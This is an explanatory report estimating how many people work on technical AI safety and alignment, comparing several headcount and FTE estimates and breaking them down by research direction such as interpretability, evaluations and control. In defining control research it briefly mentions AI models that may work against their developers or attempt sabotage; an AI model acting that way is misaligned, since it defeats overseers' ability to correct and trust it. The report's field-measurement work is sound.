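# How Many People Work on Each Area of Technical AI Alignment Research

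## What is being counted when people count alignment researchers?

Technical AI safety is research and engineering that aims to stop AI systems from causing large unintended harm. Alignment, its best-known part, is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. The people who do this work are in AI companies, universities, non-profit groups and a few government institutes, and there is no register of them. Since at least 2022, several people have tried to count them, both in total and by line of research. Their totals range from about a hundred to a few thousand.

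People mainly want the numbers to see which directions have few researchers when choosing a topic or deciding what to fund. People also cite the totals in public debate. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), the columnist Parmy Olson suggested that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, and contrasted that with the money going into more powerful systems.

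This report uses two counts throughout. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists organisations with an estimated number of staff for each. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is an annual survey of research directions, with an estimated number of people for most of them. Their estimates differ in places, partly because they count different things.

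### Technical work, alignment and the rest

Most counts separate technical from non-technical work. Building a lie detector for a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) is technical work. Non-technical work includes policy, governance and advocacy, such as drafting reporting rules for AI companies. McAleese keeps a separate table for each kind.

Some organisations appear in both of McAleese's tables. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, is listed under forecasting in both, with a small part of its staff in the technical table and a larger part in the other. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also has an entry in each.

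Alignment in the strict sense is narrower than technical safety. Arb Research defines its subject as technical work intended to keep future AI systems from having large unintended negative effects on the world. It includes getting models to follow instructions, giving them good values, containing models whose values may be bad, and making people aware of the risks. A team that assumes its model is hostile and builds safeguards around it is doing safety work, but not alignment.

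McAleese and Arb Research both count AI safety researchers, including people who work on areas other than alignment, such as computer security or tests for dangerous capabilities. Quoting their figures as numbers of "alignment researchers" may be reasonable, since many people in the field treat "alignment" and "safety" as synonyms, but a reader needs to know which one a number refers to.

### Headcount and full-time equivalents

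A headcount is the number of distinct people who do some kind of work, whatever share of their time they give it. A full-time equivalent, or FTE, is one person's full working time for a year, so two people working half time make one FTE. Statistical offices have used both units to count scientists for decades. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international guide to research statistics, gives the standard definitions. It defines FTE as the hours actually spent on research in a period, usually a year, divided by the hours that people conventionally work in that period. No one can exceed one FTE in a year, even by working overtime.

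Suppose a research group consists of a scientist who works on its project all year, a professor who gives the project 30% of her time, and an engineer who works on it full time but leaves at the end of June. The group's research effort for the year is 1 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.8 FTE. Its headcount is three over the whole year but two on 31 December. The OECD recommends taking headcounts on a fixed date, since a total over the whole year is more likely to count the same person twice when people change jobs.

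Either unit alone can mislead. Counting only people whose main job is research misses the professor and understates the effort, while counting everyone who spends any time on research overstates it. The OECD therefore asks for both figures. It also wants statisticians to carefully check anyone below 0.1 FTE (about 20 working days a year) and to exclude people with negligible contributions from both totals.

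AI safety counts mostly use FTEs, but without the surveys and administrative records that official statistics rely on. McAleese looked at each organisation's team page and published work, and at LinkedIn, then made what he called "an intuitive guess". Elsewhere in the discussion of his post, he added that he had guessed what fraction of each organisation's staff focused on AI safety, and had perhaps guessed too high in some cases. The *Methodology* page on the website for Arb Research's review describes how the team found and sorted papers, but not how it arrived at its FTE figures. An FTE in this field is best read as a rough judgement of how many full-time people the work amounts to.

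### What an agenda is

An agenda is a research direction that several papers and people share. Arb Research, which sorted the field into about 70 agendas, groups work together when it has similar methods, similar aims, or the same leaders and collaborators. Some of the resulting agendas are coherent programmes with known leaders, such as the work at the AI company Anthropic on tracing circuits inside its models. Others are very large and have no leader, and many of the people in them may not think of themselves as belonging to an agenda.

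Five research directions come up in almost every discussion of the numbers. Interpretability researchers study a model's internals to find out how it produces its outputs. Evaluations (or "evals") researchers test what a model can do and how it tends to behave, especially where either could be dangerous. Control researchers assume that a model may be working against them and look for ways to get useful work out of it while preventing sabotage. Scalable oversight researchers look for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check, for example by having two systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of goals, decisions and agency, with a view to systems much more capable than today's.

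These five areas differ in breadth. In Arb Research's scheme, control is one agenda, whereas interpretability is a family of fourteen agendas, from reverse engineering to lie detection. The scheme has no single entry for scalable oversight and lists debate and related approaches as separate agendas under the heading "Make AI solve it". McAleese places scalable oversight inside a large miscellaneous category. Whether more people work on interpretability than on control therefore depends partly on where someone drew the boundaries.

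One organisation can also pursue several agendas, and one agenda can have people in several organisations, a relation Arb Research calls "messy many-to-many". Its entry for control names the non-profit Redwood Research, the UK AISI, and three AI companies (Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic). Arb Research also lists the UK AISI under capability evaluations, debate, and a theoretical agenda on mathematical guarantees. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, appears under five interpretability agendas and presumably does not work full-time on each.

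### Three choices that every count makes

Anyone who counts researchers by research direction has to decide whom to include, what unit to use, and how to assign people to directions.

McAleese's inclusion rule covered organisations that he found to be focused on, or contributing significantly to, the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities in all areas), or related governance and advocacy. Inside the large AI companies, he looked for teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability. When a reader asked why his figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were so low, he acknowledged that this rule leaves out employees who work on safety some of the time, and that a company may have many of them. Another reader thought that the list was missing dozens of organisations that do at least some safety work.

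Arb Research applies its test to research output. It looked for papers and blog posts from the year to 30 November 2025, used only public information, and excluded work on misuse, policy and several neighbouring subjects. This method can easily miss people whose work stays inside a company. But the review does include "iterative alignment", the routine adjustment of models by the companies that train them, which it estimates at more than 500 FTEs "in some sense". McAleese's estimate for the whole technical field is about 600. Including or excluding those company teams therefore changes the total more than almost any error in estimating the size of a small non-profit.

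An inclusion rule must also specify which kinds of staff count. The OECD separates researchers, technicians and supporting staff, and classifies people by their tasks rather than by job title or degree. McAleese and Arb Research give a single figure without this split, so it may include research engineers, managers and scientists.

Researchers can be counted by headcount or in full-time equivalents (FTE). The count for each research direction depends most on how people are assigned to directions. One can give a whole organisation a single label, count each person in full under every direction they work on, or split each person's time into shares that add up to one (fractional allocation). The second method double-counts people who work on several directions, because the same working time appears more than once in the total.

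An invented organisation with ten staff shows how much the total depends on what is counted. Four researchers work full time on interpretability, and two more split their time equally between interpretability and control. One researcher runs evaluations full time, and an engineer spends half the week on evaluations and half on a commercial product. A part-time researcher works on control two days a week (0.4 of full time). The tenth person is a full-time policy analyst.

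| Way of counting | Interpretability | Control | Evaluations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the team page, under the organisation's main direction | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| FTEs of technical safety work, under the main direction | 7.9 | 0 | 0 | 7.9 |
| FTEs of technical safety work, with each person's time split | 5.0 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 7.9 |
| The same split, but only for people who work full time on safety | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 7.0 |
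| Headcount, with each person under every direction they work on | 6 | 3 | 2 | 11 |

Each row is correct under its own counting rules. Depending on the rules, interpretability has 5 to 10 people and control has zero to three. Giving each organisation a single label undercounts the smaller directions most, because they are often the second or third activity of an organisation better known for something else. The last row adds up to 11, although only nine people at the organisation do technical safety work, because the two researchers who divide their time are each counted twice. The OECD describes a similar effect when someone works for two institutions and both report them, and says that such a headcount may be read as "a sum of jobs".

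The split in the third row best shows where the effort goes, but it requires knowing how ten people spend their weeks, which an outsider usually can't tell from a team page and a list of papers.

### The organisation count and the agenda count

McAleese uses an organisation count, which means he lists organisations, gives each a number of FTEs, and adds up the numbers. His list has 70 entries, including companies, training programmes, professors' research groups, and a few individuals who work more or less alone. He gives each entry one category, so he puts all of Anthropic's technical safety staff under interpretability and all of the UK AISI's under evaluations, much as the second row of the table treats the invented organisation. But Arb Research lists thirteen safety teams at Anthropic, including teams for control, alignment evaluations and the character of its models.

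This method suits estimating a total. Most people have one main employer, so adding up employers should not count many of them twice. Readers who know an organisation can also check its entry, and McAleese corrected some entries after several readers objected. The figures by research direction are much less reliable, because the method counts everyone at an organisation under the direction it is best known for. For example, it counts a person who works on control at Anthropic under interpretability.

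In an agenda count, the estimator gives each research direction its own number or range of FTEs, regardless of where the people work. Arb Research does this for most of its agendas, and the ranges can be wide, such as 5 to 50 for control. An agenda count can include a direction whose people are scattered over several companies and a government institute, which an organisation count with one label per entry will miss. Getting a total is harder. Arb Research lets people and work appear under more than one agenda, and does not say whether its FTE figures divide a person's time among them. If they do not, adding the agendas together gives something closer to the 11 in the last row of the table than to the 7.9.

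## How were totals from one hundred to a few thousand reached?

Almost every published total is an organisation count or a rough guess at the number and size of organisations. The totals have increased severalfold since 2020. The field has certainly grown, but the people counting it have also found more organisations and included more kinds of work, so comparing old and new totals can overstate the growth.

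### The early figure of 100

Until 2022, most estimates were around 100 full-time researchers. The news site Vox put the number of technical researchers at about 50 in 2020, and a presentation from 2021 put it below 100. In a Twitter thread in 2022, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, reasoned that there were about ten AI safety groups with about ten researchers each. He thought there had been about 30 researchers in 2017. Todd later said he had written the thread off the top of his head and left out the latest year of growth. Two forum posts from 2022 gave slightly higher figures, one of about 150 and one of 100 to 200.

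Multiplying ten groups by ten people per group gives little more than an order of magnitude. If there were actually fifteen groups of fifteen people, the total would be 225 instead of 100.

### McAleese's first count

In 2022, McAleese used a list instead of multiplication to estimate the total. He treated AI safety and AI alignment as synonyms, defining them as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad). His technical table had 22 rows, each with a best estimate, lower and upper bounds, and his level of confidence. He put the most trust in web pages that listed all of an organisation's researchers, followed by people who worked there, counts of authors on its safety publications, and finally LinkedIn. His best estimates added up to 277 FTEs.

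McAleese's lower bounds add up to 99 and his upper bounds to 558. This range is too wide if the errors are independent, since he is unlikely to have guessed too high for every organisation at once. But it doesn't account for organisations he had never come across.

The largest row, with 80 people, was "Other". McAleese filled it by looking up everyone who had recently posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and keeping those who did not work at any organisation on his list. They included independent researchers, students and people in training programmes. In an earlier version, he counted forum authors without checking where they worked. He changed this after a reader pointed out that several of the best-known ones belonged to organisations he had already counted.

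McAleese also revised the non-technical table in response to readers. One argued that he had included too many staff at university centres with much broader interests, and suggested a total of about 55. He lowered several entries and ended up with 86 FTEs, with a range of 41 to 203.

The two tables total 363. McAleese rounded each part up, to 300 technical and 100 non-technical, which gives the total of 400 that people remember. In the same post, he said that a conservative order-of-magnitude estimate was still about 100. On a logarithmic scale, 300 is very close to halfway between 100 and 1,000, so rounding either way is defensible.

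### The "only 400 people" figure

80,000 Hours used a different method to reach 400. Its 2022 profile, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, originally gave a total of about 300 people for technical and non-technical work combined. The estimate was based on AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field. 80,000 Hours guessed what proportion of each organisation's listed employees worked directly on existential risk from AI. The 90% confidence interval ran from about 100 to 1,500. A reader of McAleese's post noted that the database lacked several active organisations, including the Alignment Research Center and the Centre for the Governance of AI.

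In December 2022, 80,000 Hours raised the figure to 400. Hilton (2023) explained in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* that he had taken the geometric mean of three separate estimates. One used AI Watch again. Another adapted an estimate by the researcher Gavin Leech, which included a share of academic work in computer science and other subjects. The last used McAleese's list with small changes. The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product, and it gives less weight to one very high estimate than an ordinary average does.

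| Starting point | Technical FTEs (90% interval) | Governance and strategy FTEs (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) |
| Leech's estimate, adapted | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) |
| McAleese's 2022 list, adapted | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) |
| Geometric mean | 312 | 107 |

The bottom row, recomputed from the other three, totals 419. Hilton reported "around 400", with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000, and said about three quarters of these people did technical work. He stressed that the increase from 300 reflected a better estimate, not sudden growth in the field.

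Hilton's estimate of 400 is only partly independent of McAleese's, because McAleese's list is one of its three inputs. The estimate based on Leech's work is more informative, because it shows that when Hilton included academics doing relevant research, even outside known safety groups, the technical figure was more than twice that from either of the other sources.

Hilton separately estimated that about 800 people worked in complementary roles, such as supporting the researchers, though his 90% interval ran from 2 to 2,357. Including them would bring the 2022 total to about 1,200.

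People kept citing 400 after it was out of date. In March 2024, a user called Vaipan asked on the Effective Altruism Forum what had happened to the "only 400 people" number, and dated it to 2020. McAleese replied with his own estimate from 2022, so the number was probably about two years more recent than Vaipan thought. He suggested updating it with the growth rate of 28% a year that he had calculated for technical researchers. Eighteen months of growth at that rate raises 400 to about 580. McAleese added that the true number could be much higher, because he suspected that academic work on AI safety had grown faster than the new non-profits. After finishing his next count, he posted a new total of 1,100 in the same thread.

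### The 2025 count

McAleese again began by listing organisations for *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, gave him data on organisations, and he found others with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes up the results. He then visited their websites himself.

For each organisation, he recorded the founding year, any year of closure, a category and a guess at the number of FTEs, based on its team page, LinkedIn and output. For Google DeepMind, for example, he estimated how many people the work in its published safety agenda would take. This time he gave no lower or upper bounds.

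Many of the figures seem to be guesses, judging by how round they are. In the published technical table, 33 of the 69 rows have an FTE figure that is a multiple of five, and those rows account for 415 of the 629 FTEs. Figures such as 31 for METR and 19 for Apollo Research, two groups that test AI models, look more like counts of names on a team page.

McAleese counts 70 technical organisations with 629 FTEs. Three had closed or stopped technical work by 2025: the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, a research group at New York University, and the technical side of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which moved into advocacy. Without them, there are 67 organisations with 604 FTEs, a figure he rounds to 600.

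The last line of his table gives a different total, 645, but the rows above it add up to 629, so the figure in the text is correct. The 645 is left over from the first version of the post, which listed Apart Research, a group that runs research hackathons, twice. After a reader noticed, McAleese removed one of the rows and corrected the text but not the last line of the table. The table also has only 69 rows, although he mentions 70 organisations.

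The UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic, METR, Google DeepMind, Apart Research and the interpretability company Goodfire together account for 210 FTEs, over a third of the active total. Changing any of these six figures by a third would change the total more than removing several of the small groups. Readers disputed some of the company figures in particular.

The non-technical total is about 500 FTEs, five times the figure for 2022. Much of this increase probably comes from broader criteria for what to include. Organisations that already existed in 2022 have 294 of the 489 FTEs in the published table, but McAleese counted only 86 in the whole non-technical field that year. He listed the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a university centre in Cambridge, with 4 FTEs in 2022 and 25 in 2025. A member of the centre told him that perhaps a quarter of those 25 worked on the risks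 he had in mind, and McAleese agreed that he could lower the number. The technical total of 600 is more reliable than the combined total of 1,100, which is not a suitable starting point for estimating how many people do alignment research.

### Growth rates and the early years

McAleese also estimated how fast the technical field had grown. He plotted the number of active organisations and FTEs for each year from 2010 to 2025 and fitted an exponential curve to each, which gave growth rates of 24% a year for organisations and 21% for FTEs. At those rates, the number of organisations doubles about every 3.2 years and the number of FTEs about every 3.6.

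McAleese had no actual FTE figures for most past years, so he assumed that each organisation had always been as large as it was in 2025. Google DeepMind started in 2010 and has 30 safety FTEs in his table, so his curve includes 30 DeepMind safety researchers in 2010. A reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought his figure of roughly 50 people for that year was too high, and guessed at most 30. McAleese agreed and attributed the overestimate to his assumption of constant size.

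In 2022 he used a different rule, under which an organisation starts with one FTE and grows linearly to its current size. The published table has enough data to apply both rules to the same organisations.

| Year | Technical FTEs if every organisation was always its 2025 size | Technical FTEs if every organisation grew steadily from one |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 50 | 9 |
| 2015 | 56 | 25 |
| 2016 | 108 | 34 |
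| 2022 | 386 | 158 |
| 2025 | 604 | 604 |

The middle column jumps between 2015 and 2016 because five groups started in 2016 and are counted at their present size from that year. Assuming steady growth instead, the 2015 figure is about 25, which fits the reader's memory of at most 30.

Steady growth is not always the better assumption, though. For 2022 it gives 158 FTEs, well below the 277 that McAleese counted at the time, while constant size gives 386. Some organisations hire quickly and then level off. Conjecture, a London company that started in 2022, already had 10 researchers in that year's list and still had 10 in 2025. Anthropic went from 15 to 40 over the same period, so a single growth rule cannot fit both companies.

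The choice of rule has a large effect on the growth rate, because inflating the early figures makes the later rise look smaller. Between 2010 and 2025, the FTE figures in the middle column grow by an average of 18% a year and those in the right-hand column by 32%. (McAleese's 21% differs from 18% because he fitted a curve to all the years instead of comparing the first with the last.) One reader compared his 21% with an estimate of 30–40% a year for researchers making AI more capable, and concluded that safety was growing more slowly. That may be true, but the 21% is too sensitive to the constant-size assumption to show it.

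A more direct check is to compare McAleese's two totals, which rose from 277 technical FTEs in 2022 to 604 in 2025. That is growth of about 30% a year, or 26% with his rounded figures of 300 and 600. Both rates are close to the 28% he calculated in 2022. Kidd's essay *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) gives a similar figure of 25% a year for what he calls deployed research talent, although he describes the essay as mostly "hot takes".

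McAleese reports that his 2022 model gave only 484 technical FTEs for 2025, 120 fewer than the 604 he later counted. The model seems to have fallen short because its starting figure was too low. Working back from 484 at 28% a year gives about 230 FTEs in 2022, but his own table lists 277 for that year. Starting from 277 and growing at 28% a year gives about 580 in 2025, which is within 5% of 604. The growth rate therefore held up well, at least if the two lists are comparable.

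### Do the upward revisions imply an undercount?

A commenter on the 2025 post argued that McAleese's counts were probably too low. In 2022, McAleese had estimated that there were fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but in 2025 he put the 2016 figure at more than 100. His figures for other past years had risen too. The commenter suggested that McAleese kept discovering people who had already been in the field for years when he made his earlier count. If so, there should be a similar number he had not yet discovered, and the commenter calculated that he was probably undercounting by 50–100%. For 2025, that would mean roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs instead of 604.

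McAleese replied that the revisions had two possible causes. He had included more organisations, as the commenter suspected, and had switched from assuming steady growth to assuming constant size, which raises all the early figures. He did not say how large he thought the undercount was.

Applying the steady-growth rule to both of McAleese's lists gives about 31 FTEs for 2016 from the 2022 list and about 34 from the 2025 list. Almost all of the revision for 2016 therefore comes from the change of rule, so it is not evidence that he had overlooked many people.

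The commenter has a better case for 2022. The 2025 table lists 143 FTEs across 20 organisations and individuals that were active by 2022 but had no row in McAleese's technical list that year. They include MATS, the Stanford Center for AI Safety and several professors' research groups. If they had all been that large in 2022 and he had missed all their staff, he would have undercounted by 52%. But his "Other" row of 80 people probably included some of them. If all 80 came from these organisations and individuals, the undercount would be 23%, and smaller still if the groups have grown since.

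This comparison thus supports a total no higher than about the bottom of the commenter's range. If McAleese missed the same proportion in 2025, the technical total would be between about 740 and 920 FTEs. This estimate assumes his search was no more thorough the second time, and it leaves out anyone he missed in both years.

There is also some direct evidence that the 2025 figure is too low. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, told McAleese that the center had about 18 technical FTEs, compared with 10 in the table, and that many Chinese groups were missing. The new list also has no general row for independent researchers, who made up a good part of the 80 people under "Other" in 2022. Some counts may instead be too high, since McAleese thought he might have overestimated the share of safety staff at some organisations.

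An undercount in 2022 would also mean that the field has grown more slowly than the 30% a year calculated from the two totals. Adding the missing 23–52% to the 2022 figure, and leaving 604 as it is, lowers the rate to between 13% and 21%.

### Figures in the thousands

The largest totals come from 80,000 Hours and Todd. 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control*, updated in 2026, cites McAleese's count of 1,100, says it may be an undercount, and gives the organisation's own estimate of "a few thousand people working on major AI risks". The page is a later version of Fenwick and Qureshi's *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* (2025), which first appeared two months before McAleese's count.

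This estimate covers much more than technical safety. On its page about AI systems that might seek power, 80,000 Hours notes that not all of these people focus on that risk. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, also from 80,000 Hours, gives the same estimate, and the risks it discusses include small groups using AI to seize power, easier access to biological weapons, and the mistreatment of AI systems that might have interests of their own. Someone who works on any of these could be counted among the few thousand without doing alignment research.

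Neither page lists organisations or shows a calculation behind the estimate. To explain why it thinks 1,100 is too low, 80,000 Hours says that McAleese included only organisations that explicitly brand themselves as working on AI safety. That is not quite accurate, since his table includes safety teams at general AI companies and some university research groups. But McAleese accepted a similar criticism from the Berkeley researcher, who told him that he had estimated how many people work at AI safety organisations, not how many work on AI safety.

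This makes a total above 1,100 plausible. Whether it reaches 2,000 or 4,000 depends on how many academics and company staff one includes, and 80,000 Hours does not state its criteria for including them.

80,000 Hours also gives a narrower figure in its career guide. The chapter *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number of people doing research into AI alignment and control at "probably around 1,000". Todd wrote the chapter and later reissued it under his own name as *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*. The footnote for the number cites McAleese's total of 1,100, but 500 of those people work on policy, governance and advocacy. The other 600 are technical, and even they include people doing work such as AI forecasting. The figure of 1,000 may still be about right if McAleese undercounted by enough, but that argument does not appear in the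 footnote.

Todd gave a higher number when a reader of his newsletter asked how many people worked on each type of risk. For misalignment, he was "pretty confident it's thousands rather than tens of thousands", based on his knowledge of the organisations in the field. His comment is undated, so it may refer to a different time from the guide's figure of 1,000. He also said that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record of predictions, but these were still unpublished.

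The 2026 figures are newer than McAleese's but are weaker evidence, because one uses his total and the other is an overall judgement. They do not show that the field grew from 1,100 to a few thousand in a year.

### Totals by scope

The table groups the main totals by the kind of work they cover, with the published range in brackets where there is one.

| Scope | Total | Source and date | Basis |
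|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | About 100 | Todd, 2022 | Ten groups of about ten people |
| Technical safety | 277, rounded to 300 (99–558) | McAleese, 2022 | List of organisations, plus an "Other" row |
| Technical safety | 604, rounded to 600 | McAleese, 2025 | Longer list of organisations |
| Policy, governance and advocacy | 86, rounded to 100 (41–203) | McAleese, 2022 | List of organisations |
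| Policy, governance and advocacy | About 500 | McAleese, 2025 | Longer list, with a broader scope |
| Technical and non-technical work on existential risk from AI | About 300 (100–1,500) | *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, 2022 | AI Watch database |
| Technical and non-technical work on existential risk from AI | About 400 (200–1,000) | Hilton, 2023 | Three estimates combined, one of them McAleese's |
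| The same, with complementary roles | About 1,200 | Hilton, 2023, added up here | Estimated ratio of support staff to researchers |
| Technical and non-technical safety | About 1,100 | McAleese, 2025 | Sum of his two lists |
| Alignment and control research | About 1,000 | 80,000 Hours, 2026 | McAleese's 1,100, including non-technical staff |
| Misalignment | "Thousands" | Todd, undated | Knowledge of the organisations |
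| All major risks from AI | "A few thousand" | 80,000 Hours, 2026 | Overall judgement |

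## How many people does each research direction have in the organisation count?

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* charts the size of each research direction but does not give the totals, which can be calculated from its table. Without the three organisations that had closed or stopped technical work, the table has 66 rows totalling 604 FTEs.

| Category | Organisations | FTEs | Share | Largest entry |
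|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous | 15 | 190 | 31% | Google DeepMind and Apart Research, 30 each |
| Interpretability | 10 | 122 | 20% | Anthropic, 40 |
| Evaluations | 3 | 100 | 17% | UK AI Security Institute, 50 |
| LLM safety | 14 | 82 | 14% | OpenAI, 15 |
| Reinforcement-learning safety | 3 | 29 | 5% | David Krueger's group, 15 |
| AI security | 5 | 21 | 3% | Realm Labs and Palisade Research, 6 each |
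| AI control | 2 | 11 | 2% | Redwood Research, 10 |
| Multi-agent alignment | 2 | 11 | 2% | Vincent Conitzer's group, 8 |
| Interdisciplinary | 2 | 10 | 2% | PIBBSS and ACS, 5 each |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 1% | Dovetail Research, 5 |
| Theory | 1 | 4 | 1% | Alignment Research Center, 4 |
| Six categories with one entry each | 6 | 16 | 3% | Epoch AI, 5 |
| Total | 66 | 604 | 100% | |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.

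McAleese describes only the miscellaneous category, so the other labels need interpretation. LLM safety seems to mean general safety work on large language models, judging by the groups in it. Reinforcement-learning safety covers systems that learn by trial and error from rewards, and multi-agent alignment covers interactions among several AI systems or people. The six categories with one entry each are forecasting, monitoring the reasoning a model writes before it answers, value learning, provably safe AI, brain-like AI, and "lock-in" (the risk that AI makes bad values or institutions permanent).

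Miscellaneous research, LLM safety and interpretability have the most organisations. McAleese's text says they also have the most FTEs, but evaluations rank third by that measure, with 100 FTEs to LLM safety's 82. Adding back the closed group at New York University would only raise LLM safety to 87. The three evaluations organisations average 33 FTEs each, while the 14 in LLM safety average about six.

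Leaving out closed organisations matters most for agent foundations. McAleese lists the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with 10 of the category's 18 FTEs. Without it, three groups remain, with 8 FTEs between them.

### One category per organisation

The ranking depends heavily on McAleese's rule of assigning each organisation to one category. He puts all 40 people at Anthropic under interpretability, all 30 at Google DeepMind under miscellaneous research and all 15 at OpenAI under LLM safety. But according to Arb Research, all three companies have interpretability teams, so the interpretability total excludes those at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, even though McAleese named Google DeepMind's Mechanistic Interpretability Team as an example of the teams he counted.

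Control has only Redwood Research, with 10 FTEs, and Luthien, with one, because the rule puts control researchers at larger organisations under other headings.

### Dividing up Anthropic's 40 people

Anthropic accounts for a third of the interpretability total, and it publishes enough about its teams to roughly reallocate that share. In mid-2026, its *Research* page listed five teams: Alignment, Economic Research, Frontier Red Team, Interpretability and Societal Impacts. A longer list from Anthropic adds Engineering and Science, and gives the number of posts each team has published.

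Economics, Engineering and Science do not fit McAleese's definition of technical safety. (The Science team, for example, looks at how AI can speed up scientific progress.) That leaves four teams to match to his categories:

- The Alignment team develops ways to train Anthropic's model, Claude, to be helpful, harmless and honest, and tests whether it stays that way. As Anthropic describes it, this is closest to LLM safety.
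- The Frontier Red Team studies what advanced models can do in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, which belongs under evaluations.
- The Interpretability team stays where it is.
- The Societal Impacts team studies how people use Claude and how it affects them, according to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page. The miscellaneous category is the best fit.

Assuming McAleese's figure of 40 people, an equal split gives each of the four teams 10. If team size is instead proportional to the number of posts, Alignment, with 50 of the 153 posts, has about 13 people. The Frontier Red Team (38 posts) has about 10, Interpretability (35) about 9 and Societal Impacts (30) about 8.

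| Category | McAleese's table | Anthropic split equally | Anthropic split by posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous | 190 | 200 | 198 |
| Interpretability | 122 | 92 | 91 |
| Evaluations | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| LLM safety | 82 | 92 | 95 |
| AI control | 11 | 11 | 11 |

Interpretability loses about 30 FTEs, a quarter of its total, under either split, and evaluations move past it into second place. Interpretability ties with LLM safety for third under the equal split and comes fourth under the split by posts.

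Neither split gives the actual team sizes, because some teams publish more per person than others, and the team lists are from 2026 while the figure of 40 is from 2025. But evaluations would stay ahead of interpretability under almost any realistic division. Without Anthropic, interpretability has 82 FTEs and evaluations have 100. If 10 of the 40 people at Anthropic work on evaluations, at least 29 of the other 30 would have to work on interpretability for it to keep second place.

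That would leave one person for everything else, which does not fit what is known about the other teams. In 2025, Anthropic named ten members of a Safeguards Research Team that works on resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), automated attacks on models, and monitoring. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* reported that a new institute inside the company had about 30 people, from the Frontier Red Team, Societal Impacts and the economics team. This is only a rough check, because some of them are economists or new hires, but it suggests that the two splits' estimate of 18 to 20 people for the Frontier Red Team and Societal Impacts is not too high.

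The order of interpretability and LLM safety is much less certain. Both have 82 FTEs without Anthropic, so the larger one is whichever has more of Anthropic's staff. McAleese counts scalable oversight as miscellaneous, and the whole Alignment team could arguably go there too. LLM safety would then stay at 82 and interpretability would be third. If we instead leave out Societal Impacts and divide the 40 among the other three teams, interpretability and LLM safety still tie for third, with about 95 each.

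Control gains no FTEs in this example because Anthropic's website does not list it as a separate team, but Arb Research includes it among the company's thirteen safety teams. An equal split over those thirteen gives each about three people, which raises control from 11 FTEs to 14 and lowers interpretability to 85, or 88 if the "Model Psychiatry" team also counts as interpretability. This probably overcorrects, since an equal split over a long list understates the larger teams, and Interpretability may well be one of them.

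### What is in the miscellaneous category?

Almost a third of the field is in a category that says little about what people work on. McAleese describes it as mostly empirical research that is not purely about language models, such as scalable oversight, robustness to deliberate attacks, and jailbreaks, along with work that covers several areas. His 15 entries fall into four groups:

| Kind of organisation | Entries | FTEs |
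|---|---|---|
| Training programmes and research hubs | MATS, Apart Research, Constellation, the London Initiative for AI Safety | 78 |
| Non-profits and smaller companies | FAR, Conjecture, LawZero, GoodAI, the Center for AI Safety, Aligned AI | 47 |
| University researchers | Stanford Center for AI Safety, Jacob Steinhardt, Dawn Song, Roman Yampolskiy | 35 |
| Large AI company | Google DeepMind | 30 |

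The largest group, with 41% of the category, is organisations where people train or share a workplace. They are classed as miscellaneous because they host many kinds of research, so even someone who spends a year on interpretability at one of them counts as miscellaneous.

The same is true of Google DeepMind. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe the work of its AGI Safety and Alignment Team under seven headings:

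- control and monitorability, which includes checking a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour;
- "deep alignment", which means getting alignment methods into the company's Gemini models;
- interpretability;
- amplified oversight, the company's term for scalable oversight;
- alignment evaluations;
- frontier safety, which covers risk assessments and the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities;
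- causal alignment, a more theoretical study of agents and their goals.

Only amplified oversight clearly matches McAleese's description of miscellaneous research. Most of the other headings obviously belong elsewhere in his table. The mismatch is also likely to grow, because Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, expect the team to spend an increasing share of its effort on deep alignment and control.

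The miscellaneous category is so large that if 6% of its people worked on control, the number of control researchers would double.

One way around the problem is to leave out the miscellaneous category and calculate shares of the 414 FTEs with a more specific label. Interpretability then has 29%, evaluations 24%, LLM safety 20% and control 3%. These shares are only right for the whole field if the people in the miscellaneous category divide their time the same way as everyone else, which nobody has checked.

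### Categories that depend on one organisation

The UK AI Security Institute makes up exactly half of the evaluations category, and METR and Apollo Research make up the rest. But the institute also lists alignment and control among its research areas, alongside work closer to evaluations, such as testing how much AI systems can help with cyberattacks. It says it has more than 100 technical staff, compared with McAleese's figure of 50, but not how many work in each area. Counting 100 people there under evaluations would bring the category to 150 and put it ahead of interpretability, even without moving anyone at Anthropic.

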